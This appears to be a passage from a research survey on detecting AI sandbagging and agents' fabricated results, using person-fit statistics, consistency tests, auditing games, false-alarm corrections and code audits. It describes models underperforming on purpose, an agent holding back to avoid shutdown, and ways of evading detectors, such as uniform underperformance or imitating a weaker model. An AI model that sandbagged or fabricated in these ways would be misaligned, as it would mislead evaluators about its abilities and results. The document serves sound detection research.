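A strong model may not need any such correction. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, its accuracy dropped from 96.8% to 32.0%, which is still above chance. Its answers were spread almost evenly across A, B, C and D (65, 73, 50 and 62 times), with a normalized entropy of 0.99. Neither test would flag these answers, so an evaluator would have to look at which questions the model got wrong.

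## Difficulty profiles, inconsistent answers and blind tests of sandbagging detection

The questions a model misses may reveal sandbagging even when its score and answer letters look natural. A real beginner mostly fails hard questions, and a strong model imitating one has to predict which questions those are. An evaluator can also reword a question to see whether the answer changes, or look for signs of strategy in a series of scores.

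### Easy questions wrong, hard questions right

Item response theory, which comes from human testing, gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The value a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Statisticians estimate all three from the answers of many test-takers.

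Suppose a test has ten easy questions (b = −1.5), ten medium ones (b = 0) and ten hard ones (b = 1.5), all with a = 1.5. Two models each get 15 right, which puts both at θ = 0.

| Questions | Chance of a correct answer at θ = 0 | Model A, correct out of 10 | Model B, correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 9 | 5 |
| Medium | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Hard | 10% | 1 | 5 |

Model A has the profile of a mediocre model. Model B misses half the easy questions and solves half the hard ones, which is what a strong model would do if it failed half the test at random. A person-fit statistic measures how unusual such a pattern is. It starts with the log-likelihood of the answers, where xᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

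l = Σ [xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

The statistician subtracts the value of l expected at that ability from the observed l, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of l. The result, l_z, is about −0.1 for Model A and −6.2 for Model B. Honest models should mostly have l_z values within two or three units of zero.

The difficulty profile matters because a total score is easy to fake. According to Cacioli, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, and that a model or its operators could shape its scores at will. But a model that matches a weaker model's score may still have a different profile. Gan and colleagues compared their weakened Qwen model with the smaller model it imitated, at a setting where the two had about the same score. The smaller model's correct answers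 became much rarer as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.60. The correlation was only −0.35 for the weakened model, because it got more easy questions wrong and more hard ones right.

When people sorted the models' errors into types such as faulty calculation and misunderstanding, the two distributions were practically the same, so individual mistakes did not reveal the difference. The difficulty estimates in this study are rough because they came from only twelve sets of answers.

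### Person-fit on real models

A larger experiment measured models' safety rather than their ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used 196 harmful requests and counted a refusal as a correct answer. To make models look safer than usual, they used prompts saying that the models were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied to every request, some to a single category of harm, and some only to requests with a trigger phrase. The researchers set the threshold for l_z so that it flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models.

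| Where the model changed its behaviour | Share of runs that person-fit flagged |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

A person-fit statistic works well when a model changes its behaviour on only part of the test, because the parts then fit different values of θ. A model that changes by the same amount everywhere resembles an honest model with a different θ, so the statistic has little to detect. The same should apply to ability tests, where a sandbagger that answered every question as a model with a lower θ would have a normal profile.

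The researchers compared each model's estimated level with an earlier estimate to catch uniform changes. This flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. The combination needs an earlier measurement that the evaluator trusts. A new model has none, and if a model also sandbagged on the earlier test, its level will not appear to have changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that models following a prompt may be easier to catch than models that scheme on their own.

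An odd profile can have innocent causes. A question that is hard for most models may be easy for one that specialises in the subject or had the answer in its training data. The estimates can also be unstable. On one of the benchmarks in the study, the researchers fitted the statistical model separately to two halves of their sample. For the 25 questions with the highest a in one half, the estimates of a from the other half were only 28% as large. Statistical constraints on the estimates raised this figure to 68%.

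### The same question in different words

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Lies*, propose a test called Cross-Context Consistency, or C³. They argue that a model that lacks an ability is confused in the same way each time, whereas a model that feigns weakness has to choose how to appear weak, and its choices may not match from one wording to the next. The basic version of C³ collects answers to several paraphrases and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two answers u and v is

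d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. C³ averages the distances, and a high average suggests sandbagging. The method requires neither access to the model's internals nor training examples of sandbagging.

A simpler calculation with right and wrong answers shows that a sandbagging model can be much less consistent than an honest model with the same score. The honest model can also be quite inconsistent, which limits the use of inconsistency as a sign of sandbagging. Suppose a model knows every answer on a four-option test but gives the right one only 60% of the time, deciding afresh for each wording. Over five paraphrases, it will give both right and wrong answers to 91% of the questions. An honest model that knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest also scores 60%. If it guesses afresh each time, it will give mixed answers to 41%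 of the questions.

Research confirms that honest models' mistakes can be unstable. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) developed a different measure with the same abbreviation. They put an irrelevant sentence before a question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and compared 30 answers with and without such additions. Answers that changed more were more likely to be wrong. The stability of the answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.917 on arithmetic problems, but only 0.597 on school statistics questions. A high rate of inconsistency may only mean that a model is guessing, so an evaluator needs to compare a suspected model with honest models that have similar scores.

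Lin and colleagues tried C³ on real language models, some prompted and some trained to sandbag. Their companion paper, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, reports that C³ caught 67% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%. It also shows that an evaluation can overstate how well a detector works. Another method, which looked for signs of lying in the embeddings, had learned to tell the models apart instead of recognising deception. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but 2% when both came from the same model.

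C³ could still miss a sandbagger that applies a fixed rule, such as failing every question about viruses, because rewording a question does not change its subject. Comparing contexts may work better than comparing paraphrases if the model sandbags only when it recognises a test. The evaluator would ask each question once as an exam question and once as a user might casually ask it. A model that does much better on the casual version deserves further study if honest models do about equally well on both.

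An evaluator who can edit a model's written reasoning can check for sandbagging more directly. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* examined 2,419 questions that GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly under a neutral prompt but wrongly under one designed to induce sandbagging. Replacing a model's reasoning with its reasoning from the neutral prompt nearly always restored the correct answer. The models had kept the ability, and the reasoning had led them to the wrong answer.

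### A likelihood ratio for a series of scores

An agent that takes a series of tests may plan its performance across all of them. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game. A simulated agent takes 50 tests, and each action has its own probabilities of scoring 0, 10, 20, 50, 70 or 90 points for danger. The agent aims for a high total, but if the total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut the agent down. Otherwise they release it, and it can act freely for a set number of further steps. The best strategy is to hold back during the tests whenever the later reward outweighs the points given up.

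The test compares two explanations for the scores r₁, r₂ and so on. One is incapacity, which Dyer and colleagues represent by an agent that always takes the least dangerous action. The other is the best strategy in the game. The likelihood ratio is

Λ = Π P(rₜ | incapacity) / Π P(rₜ | strategy)

A large Λ favours incapacity and a small one favours strategy. With a generous limit of 1,000 points, the strategic agent takes the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tests before it starts to hold back. That action has a 75% probability of scoring 90, compared with 1% for the least dangerous action. If the first two scores are both 90, their probability is 0.75² = 0.56 under strategy and 0.01² = 0.0001 under incapacity, which favours strategy by more than 5,000 to one.

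The test was almost perfect in simulations with a limit of 500 points, even when the agent expected a very large reward after its release. It was almost useless with a limit of 100 points and 100 steps of freedom after release. A single score of 90 would nearly use up that limit, so the strategic agent had to behave like an incapable one from the start. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict the limit is and how much freedom they would have later.

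This is the only one of the three signs in this section whose evidence comes entirely from simulated agents. A real evaluator would not know the agent's strategy or the exact probability of each score. The assumed incapacity is also extreme, since most honest models have some ability and occasionally do well. An agent that knew about the test could also choose a strategy other than the best one in the game.

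### Five models and a team of auditors

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. A second team, the auditors, had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they sandbagged. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science, computer security and tic-tac-toe. To prove that a sandbagging model had the hidden ability, the first team had to show that a secret password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test.

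In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' transcripts, write their own prompts, examine internal activity and compare each suspect with a weaker model they knew to be honest. The rules did not let them compare the suspects with one another, so they could not use the main idea of central statistical monitoring. In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct solutions.

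For each model, the auditors gave a probability that it was sandbagging. They had to give at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

| Model | Truth | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

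The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first round and two in the second. Coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. After the first round, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The scoring rules probably led them to exaggerate their confidence, and one team's results on so few models can't establish how often such methods fail. The result is still a warning, because the auditors were specialists and knew that some of the models might be sandbagging.

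### What misled the auditors

The auditors had done better in a trial game with simpler models, where they caught one of two sandbaggers, became suspicious of the other and wrongly accused nobody. In the main game, Cedar imitated a genuinely weaker model so well that the auditors could find nothing suspicious in its transcripts. For example, one question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. Cedar correctly answered 11 when it had the password. Without it, Cedar worked through the list and answered 8, while the weaker model answered 6 after similar reasoning.

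The benign models looked worse because the first team had given two of them harmless but strange habits. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. An AI system that helped the auditors read transcripts also flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half. The auditors suspected Yew, a copy of their own trusted model padded with extra layers that did nothing, because they expected a model of its size to be more capable.

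Prompts were no more reliable. The auditors tried some that might bring out hidden ability and others that should not have helped, such as Bible verses. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor baseline.

Asking a model whether it sandbags has a similar problem. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested ordinary models with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions, Llama-3.1-8B on six, and three other ordinary models on none.

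Probes of internal activity did better. They indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to change their verdict.

Detectors that use a model's output statistics instead of human judgment can also fail. In November 2026, Gan and colleagues reported that such detectors failed against an adversary who had adapted the model to them.

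These failures limit what we can conclude from a clean transcript. Bloom and Taylor, in *White Box Control at UK AISI*, report that the institute found no overt signs of sandbagging in its recent test runs. This is only mildly reassuring, because the auditors also found no such signs in Cedar.

### Why training helped, and why it raised false alarms

In the second round, the auditors took one correct solution by a Claude model and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been sandbagging the most. A single example can do this because a sandbagging model already has the ability and only has to stop suppressing it, while a model that is weak at chemistry can't learn much from one solved problem.

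The auditors ran out of time before they could try this on the security challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. They believe this would have exposed Oak's sandbagging, but the increase overstated its extent, since the password raised the score by only 13 points.

Training also improved some honest models. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained ten on part of the reasoning test. An honest model can have abilities it doesn't normally use, perhaps because it misinterprets the format or uses a poor approach. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

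The auditors probably added to the false alarms by testing each model after every round of training and keeping the best result, which inflates the apparent gain even if training has no effect. For a model with a true score of 50% on a 100-question test, the best of ten independent measurements would average nearly eight points too high. An evaluator could avoid this by choosing the best round using half of the questions and measuring the gain on the other half.

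Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do may not care whether its earlier underperformance was honest. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may deceive in other ways. It adds that outside testers often can't train a model, and that perfect examples to train on are hard to produce for messy, open-ended tasks.

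*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that needs similar access. It adds random noise to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. An honest model gets steadily worse as the noise increases, but a sandbagging model may improve, probably because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it destroys the ability. Taylor and colleagues tried a related method after their game and got ambiguous results.

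### Low effort on agentic tasks

An agent can underperform without choosing a wrong answer, for example by stopping a search early, ignoring a useful tool or skipping a step such as testing its code. The auditors noticed that Oak often failed the security challenges through faulty tool calls, but they could not treat this as proof because their trusted model made some of the same mistakes. Gan and colleagues found a similar difficulty with their weakened Qwen model. Its tool-call errors closely resembled those of the naturally weaker model, although its multiple-choice errors did not.

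Honest agents also leave things undone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, each agent had one paid credit for the strongest review tool available, but only one of the two final runs used it. The agents also acknowledged rules about how long to spend on exploration and later ignored them. The researchers attribute this to poor memory management over several days rather than deliberate underperformance. An unused tool is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, especially late in a long run.

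Early stopping may be more informative, because ordinary agents tend to carry on for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents with a search tool rarely stopped to answer, even after judging five results useless. An agent of this kind that gave up after one poor result would be unusual. The pattern did not hold for Search-R1, a model trained specifically to search.

The best comparison is with the same agent on similar tasks when it has no reason to hold back. *Propensities Please* (2026) applies this idea to multi-step data-analysis tasks. A note before each question describes it as part of a test of whether models could falsify research results. The researchers then train the model on documents that make this claim more believable and check whether its performance falls. Because the tasks are actually harmless, a drop would show that the model tends to sandbag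 on tests it believes measure dangerous abilities.

In such an experiment, an evaluator could run each of 100 tasks twice, with and without the note. Suppose the agent solves 24 tasks only without the note and eight only with it, and gets the same result both times on the other 68. If the note made no difference, the 32 changed results should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about seven times in 1,000. The evaluator could make the same comparison for the number of tool calls, the time spent and the share of runs in which the agent tested its own code. A difference would still need explaining, because a note about dangerous research might also make an honest agent more cautious.

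In 2025 Anthropic studied models prompted to underperform on machine-learning tasks. It was not yet worried, because people would have noticed the sandbagging it observed, and it expected undetected sandbagging to require better planning and more situational awareness. This is much less reassuring now, given OpenAI's doubts about catching covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra.

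## How much data the tests need and how often they raise false alarms

A flagged agent may still be honest. The chance of this depends on the test and on how common fabrication is among the agents being tested. An evaluator who runs hundreds of tests, or treats related numbers as independent evidence, will flag some honest agents by chance.

### From a flag to a probability

Let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The test correctly flags a share sπ of all sources and wrongly flags a share f(1 − π), so the positive predictive value (PPV) is

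PPV = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

Hartgerink works out a best case for testing human researchers, about 2% of whom admit to fraud when asked. Suppose a test catches every fabricator and flags only 5% of honest researchers. Among 1,000 researchers, it flags all 20 fabricators and 49 honest people, so 20 of the 69 flags are correct, a PPV of 29%. About seven in ten flags are therefore false, not about one in three, as Hartgerink's thesis mistakenly states. If 30% of the researchers fabricated data, the same test would flag 300 fabricators and 35 honest people, for a PPV of 90%.

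The table also covers a weaker test that catches only 40% of fabricators. The false positive rate is 5% throughout.

| Base rate | PPV, sensitivity 100% | PPV, sensitivity 40% | Fabricators among unflagged sources, sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 14% | 1% |
| 10% | 69% | 47% | 7% |
| 30% | 90% | 77% | 21% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% | 39% |

Nobody knows how often people fabricate data. The 2% estimate relies on researchers' own admissions, so it may be too low. Mo and colleagues cite an audit by editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* that found false data in 44% and fabricated data in 26% of 153 submitted trials, but it covers only trials whose patient-level data the editors analysed.

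### Why frequent fabricators are easier to screen

A flag is more likely to be correct when an agent fabricates often, because there are fewer honest runs to flag by mistake and more fabricated ones to catch. Yang and colleagues found misconduct in 36 of 231 runs, on tasks where an honest agent had to admit failure. At that 16% base rate, Hartgerink's ideal test would have a PPV of 79%, compared with 29% for human researchers.

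A high base rate makes a passing run less reassuring, as the last column of the table shows. It may also make a comparison with the agent's other runs fail, because too many of those runs are fabricated.

The base rate also varies with the agent, the task and the judge. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, a second AI judge checked a sample of 30 papers and passed twice as many as the official judge. An evaluator should therefore measure the base rate by having people check a random sample of runs. If they find fabrication in 15 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 9% and 24%. The PPV of the test with 40% sensitivity would then be between about 43% and 71%.

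### What a flag is worth

In the lung-disease trial with planted data, seven of the 178 sites had invented patients. The monitoring rule flagged 45 sites, including six of those seven. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was therefore 13%, so a sponsor would have to investigate seven or eight flagged sites to find one with invented data. Choosing 45 sites at random would find about two of the seven. Of the 133 unflagged sites, only one (less than 1%) had invented patients.

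A high PPV can be much less informative. In one study listed by Cragg and colleagues, monitors found major or critical problems at 37 of 42 flagged sites, a PPV of 88%, but they also found such problems at 34 of 42 unflagged sites. In another study, 11 of 12 flagged sites had a problem but only one had a serious problem, so the PPV was 92% for any problem and 8% for serious problems.

Whether to follow up a flag depends on the costs. An investigation pays for itself on average if

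PPV > (cost of the investigation) / (cost of missing a fabrication)

At a PPV of 13%, investigating a flag is worthwhile if missing a fabrication is at least 7.5 times as bad as carrying out an investigation. Visiting a hospital is expensive, but an evaluator can often open an agent's execution log or rerun a short script in minutes. A PPV of 13% may therefore be high enough for deciding what to investigate, though it is far too low to justify withdrawing an agent or accusing the person who used it.

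A follow-up can also reach the wrong conclusion if the investigator expects to find fabrication. Hartgerink recommends giving the flagged data to a researcher who does not know the test result. For agents, the evaluator could mix flagged and unflagged runs before giving them to the investigator.

### Many tests on many sources

The ESPS2 analysis ran 838 tests on each of 60 centres, or 50,280 in all. If every centre had been honest and every test independent, about 2,500 tests would still have been significant at the 5% level.

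Counting significant tests is therefore a poor way to find fraud. De Viron and colleagues report 48 significant tests at the fraudulent centre. If they used the 5% level, that is barely more than the 42 expected by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 838 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/838, or 0.00006. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but makes each test much less sensitive. Suppose a fabricated average typically lies three standard errors from the expected value. A single test at the 5% level would detect it 85% of the time. Correcting for 838 tests would reduce that to 16%, and correcting for all 50,280 tests would reduce it to 3%.

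The Bonferroni correction keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% even when the tests are correlated, but correlation makes it stricter than necessary. If all 838 tests measured the same thing, they would amount to one test, and a threshold of 0.05 would be enough.

### Controlling the share of false flags

An evaluator who can check flagged runs cheaply may accept some false alarms as long as most flags are right. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to do this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

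p₍ₖ₎ ≤ αk / m

It then flags the k sources with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate (the average share of flags that are false) is at most α.

Suppose ten agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024, with the other five above 0.2. At the 5% level, Bonferroni flags only the first agent, because its threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first five, because the fifth p-value is below 0.05 × 5/10 = 0.025. Its advantage over Bonferroni is largest when many sources are dishonest, so it may suit agents better than hospitals.

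With either correction, only two of the 60 overall centre scores in ESPS2 remain significant, those of Centre A (p = 0.00001) and the fraudulent centre (p = 0.00007). Centre A was innocent, but correcting for chance cannot remove a real difference that has an innocent cause.

Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps its guarantee under certain kinds of positive correlation. For any other kind of correlation, an evaluator can restore the guarantee by dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.7 for 60 tests. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail without this correction even for two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed data, where statisticians had long believed it held. In the paper's counterexample, which GPT-5.6 Pro found, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% when the nominal rate is 1%, so the excess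 may be small in practice.

The larger problem is that the guarantee applies only to the average over many data sets. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests with a typical correlation of 0.1. On average, the share of flags that were false stayed close to the expected 9%, but its standard deviation across data sets was about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for independent tests. Strong correlations that link many tests can make the procedure what Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, call "bursty", meaning that most lists contain no false flags and a few contain a great many. An organisation that screens thousands of runs could see this after a software update that changes how every agent rounds its results.

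### Combining weak evidence

Fisher's method combines several tests of one source into a single p-value. For K independent tests, it calculates

X = −2 Σ ln pₖ

and compares X with a chi-square distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. Ten tests that each give p = 0.1 are individually unremarkable, but together they give X = 46 and a combined p-value of 0.0008.

That result holds only if the tests are independent. If all ten were copies of one another, together they would provide no more evidence than a single p = 0.1, and Fisher's method at the 5% level would flag 21% of honest sources. Betensky and Chiou found a similar effect when they pooled p-values from simulated honest trials. When the measurements had a correlation of 0.5, the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test rose with the number of measurements per trial, from 24% with 17 to 50% with 60 and 85% with 500.

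The remedy is to measure how the combined score is distributed in genuine data with the same correlations. De Viron and colleagues did this by resampling. For agents, an evaluator could run all the tests on a few hundred runs known to be genuine, then flag only runs that score above the 95th percentile of that set.

When there is no such sample, the p-values can instead be combined using their harmonic mean, which is less sensitive to correlation. For the ten tests it is 0.1, so their agreement does not make the result more significant. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also warns that many very small p-values come from approximations, and an error that is negligible at 0.05 can be larger than the p-value itself at one in a million.

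### Rerunning an agent

An agent can repeat a task 50 times in a day, whereas a hospital cannot enrol the same patients again, so the sample size for agents depends largely on budget. However, numbers from one run often share a data set, a baseline or a mistake, so they contain less information than an equal number of independent values.

The adjustment is the one used earlier for models that share errors. If each run supplies b numbers and any two numbers from the same run have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size of n numbers is

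n_eff = n / [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 numbers from 50 runs of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within each run, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 numbers provide as much information as about 208 independent ones. The same total provides more information when it comes from more runs.

| How the evaluator collects 1,000 numbers | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 10 runs of 100 | 48 |
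| 50 runs of 20 | 208 |
| 200 runs of 5 | 556 |
| 1,000 runs of 1 | 1,000 |

With 50 runs, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.2 = 250, however many numbers each run supplies. The terminal-digit test needs about 140 numbers to detect a digit that appears 20% of the time and 560 to detect one that appears 15% of the time, so an effective sample size of 208 is enough for the first but not the second.

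For a digit test, ρ measures how much more often two numbers from the same run share a last digit than chance predicts. ρ may be close to zero even when the values themselves are strongly related. If ρ is 0.2 and the evaluator ignores it, the chi-square statistic for an honest agent will average 43 instead of 9, and the test will flag that agent about 94% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that separate runs are independent, which is doubtful when one model produces them all. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge ten times whether each answer was correct. On the set where half the answers were correct, the correlation (ρ) between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repeats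 would hardly help, because the effective number of independent judgments cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5.

Whether to rerun one task or test more tasks depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation in agents' results into differences between tasks and differences between attempts at the same task. To check whether one reported score is plausible, the evaluator needs repeated attempts at that task, and 20 reruns are far more useful than one. To estimate how often a model fabricates in general, 20 different tasks are better than 20 attempts at one, because a task that provokes fabrication once will probably do so again.

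### Checking repeatedly over time

Testing repeatedly as data arrive gives an honest agent more chances to be flagged by mistake. If an evaluator tests all the data so far at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, an honest agent has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 batches the chance is 25%, and it keeps rising as batches are added.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems where one AI model grades another. A common test that repeatedly compares recent scores with earlier ones raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanging data streams from one data set and 67% of those from another. A sequential test, designed for continuous checking, raised one in about 3% and still detected most of the real changes.

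Many sequential tests use an e-process, a running score that starts at 1. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) defines it as a score whose expected value, if the data are honest, is at most 1 whenever the evaluator decides to stop. For honest data, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, the evaluator can check the score as often as desired and flag the source only if it reaches 20.

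Suppose honest numbers end in 0 one time in ten, and the evaluator suspects that a fabricator's numbers would end in 0 twice as often. Each final 0 multiplies the score by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and any other final digit multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. An honest agent's score is expected to stay at 1, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1. If the agent's numbers do end in 0 twice as often, the score will reach 20 after roughly 70 numbers on average. These multipliers assume independent digits, so when numbers within a run are related, the evaluator should update the score once per run.

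*E-valuator* (2025) applies the idea to agents as they work. A second model scores the run after each step, and the test compares how common such scores are in failed and successful runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that sets the alarm threshold from past runs. This variant can catch more failures, but its error guarantee holds only with high probability. The method detects runs that are going wrong, and nobody appears to have tested it on fabricated results.

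An auditor may also want to choose the next task based on earlier answers, for example by giving an agent more of the tasks on which its results looked odd. This makes ordinary p-values unreliable. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes so that the auditor can choose tasks this way and stop at any time.

### Likelihood ratios as evidence of fabrication

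A p-value doesn't account for how likely a fabricator would be to produce the same data. Treating a small p-value as a small chance of innocence is the prosecutor's fallacy, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) warns that generative AI will make it more common in science.

Klaassen (2014), in *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies*, argues that misconduct committees should use the method of forensic statistics instead:

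odds of fabrication after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | fabrication) / P(evidence | honesty)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. This approach requires the committee to state the strength of the evidence and the base rate separately. The ratio can also provide evidence that a source is innocent, whereas a large p-value only indicates a lack of evidence against it.

In the earlier example, seven of 20 blood pressures end in 0. An honest site would produce exactly seven zeros 0.20% of the time. A site that invents its readings and ends 30% of them in 0 would do so 16.4% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 83. But some fabricators use a random-number generator, which produces zeros no more often than an honest site does.

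| Assumed behaviour of fabricators | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fabrication, base rate 2% | Probability of fabrication, base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overuse 0 | 83 | 63% | 97% |
| Half overuse 0, half use a generator | 42 | 46% | 95% |
| One in ten overuses 0, the rest use a generator | 9 | 16% | 80% |
| All use a generator | 1 | 2% | 30% |

The readings and the p-value (0.0024) are the same in every row. At a base rate of 2%, the conclusion ranges from probable fabrication to no evidence, depending on which method we assume fabricators use. This dependence is the main objection to likelihood ratios, and it is serious because we have little reliable information about fabricators' methods. Hartgerink points out that the known human cases are those someone detected, so they overrepresent clumsy methods.

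Klaassen's own example shows how much the choice of model matters. Someone had filed a complaint about a 2012 psychology paper in which three group averages lay almost on a straight line in study after study. Klaassen modelled fabrication as a correlation between the errors in the three groups, which would keep the averages closer to the line. All 12 ratios were above 2, compared with three of 21 in similar studies by other researchers. Even if the true averages lay exactly on a line, an honest study's ratio would exceed 2 a quarter of the time, and all 12 would do so about six times in 100 million.

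That pattern is hard to explain by chance, but the ratios overstate the evidence for fabrication. Klaassen chose whichever correlation fitted each study best, so a ratio could never fall below 1 and no result could count in a researcher's favour. Klaassen defends this by arguing that very good science cannot make up for bad science, and suggests multiplying the ratios of independent studies. Doing this for the 21 comparison studies, which were included to represent normal research, gives a ratio of more than 4,000 to one in favour of fabrication.

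Fixing the fabrication model in advance avoids this bias. The ratio then averages 1 for honest data, as in the e-process for final zeros. But the test can then miss other methods of fabrication. If a fabricator overuses 5 instead of 0 as the final digit, final zeros become slightly rarer than in honest data, and the score drifts towards zero as the invented numbers accumulate.

Evaluators have a better chance of building a realistic model of fabrication for agents than for people, because they can tell an agent to invent results for hundreds of tasks, count the patterns and use those frequencies in the ratio. An agent that fabricates unprompted may produce different patterns, so evaluators need to check the frequencies against confirmed cases. They also need a realistic model of honest reporting. Many honest hospitals round blood pressure to the nearest 10, and if rounding is as common among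 honest sites as the overuse of zeros is among fabricators, seven readings out of 20 ending in zero are hardly evidence of fabrication.

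## Checking code, logs and repeated runs

Evaluators can often confirm fabrication from the agent's own files, whether they need confirmed cases to build a likelihood ratio or are following up a flag. Unlike a clinic, an agent leaves code that they can read and rerun, and an execution log that they can compare with its report. These checks can work even if the invented numbers look natural.

The simplest check is whether the agent ran anything. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of stored answers for claims that a computer had run a calculation. The search found 26. Automated judges narrowed these to ten, and two experts compared those ten with the code and its output and confirmed that all were fabricated. The search recognised only certain wordings, so it probably missed others.

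### FabScore step by step

FabScore, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, guides a coding agent through an audit of an AI-written paper and its code. It has four stages:

1. Result extraction: the agent lists every number in the tables and results text, and every figure, as a separate claim. It leaves out settings such as the number of training rounds.
2. Static analysis: the agent reads the paper, code and saved outputs without running anything. This settles some claims, for instance when a log contains the reported number or the code plainly contradicts the paper.
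3. Code execution: for each claim still open, the agent runs the smallest command that could settle it. If a file is missing, it first tries to recreate the file with the paper's own scripts.
4. Verdict: the agent marks the claim as verified, fabricated or unverifiable.

The three fabrication verdicts are for code that used different data, followed a different procedure, or produced different results from those the paper reports. If several apply, the claim gets the first one that applies, in that order. If the code is missing, the claim is unverifiable, because a fabrication verdict requires evidence that contradicts the paper.

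An auditor has to read the code as well as rerun it. Rerunning the script described earlier, which added noise to a fixed success rate, would give a similar score and seem to confirm the paper. Reading was also enough to catch most of the 206 claims whose numbers did not match the agent's results. The number conflicted with a saved log or file in 86% of them, conflicted with a rerun in only 10%, and was mathematically impossible in another 3%.

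### How accurate FabScore is

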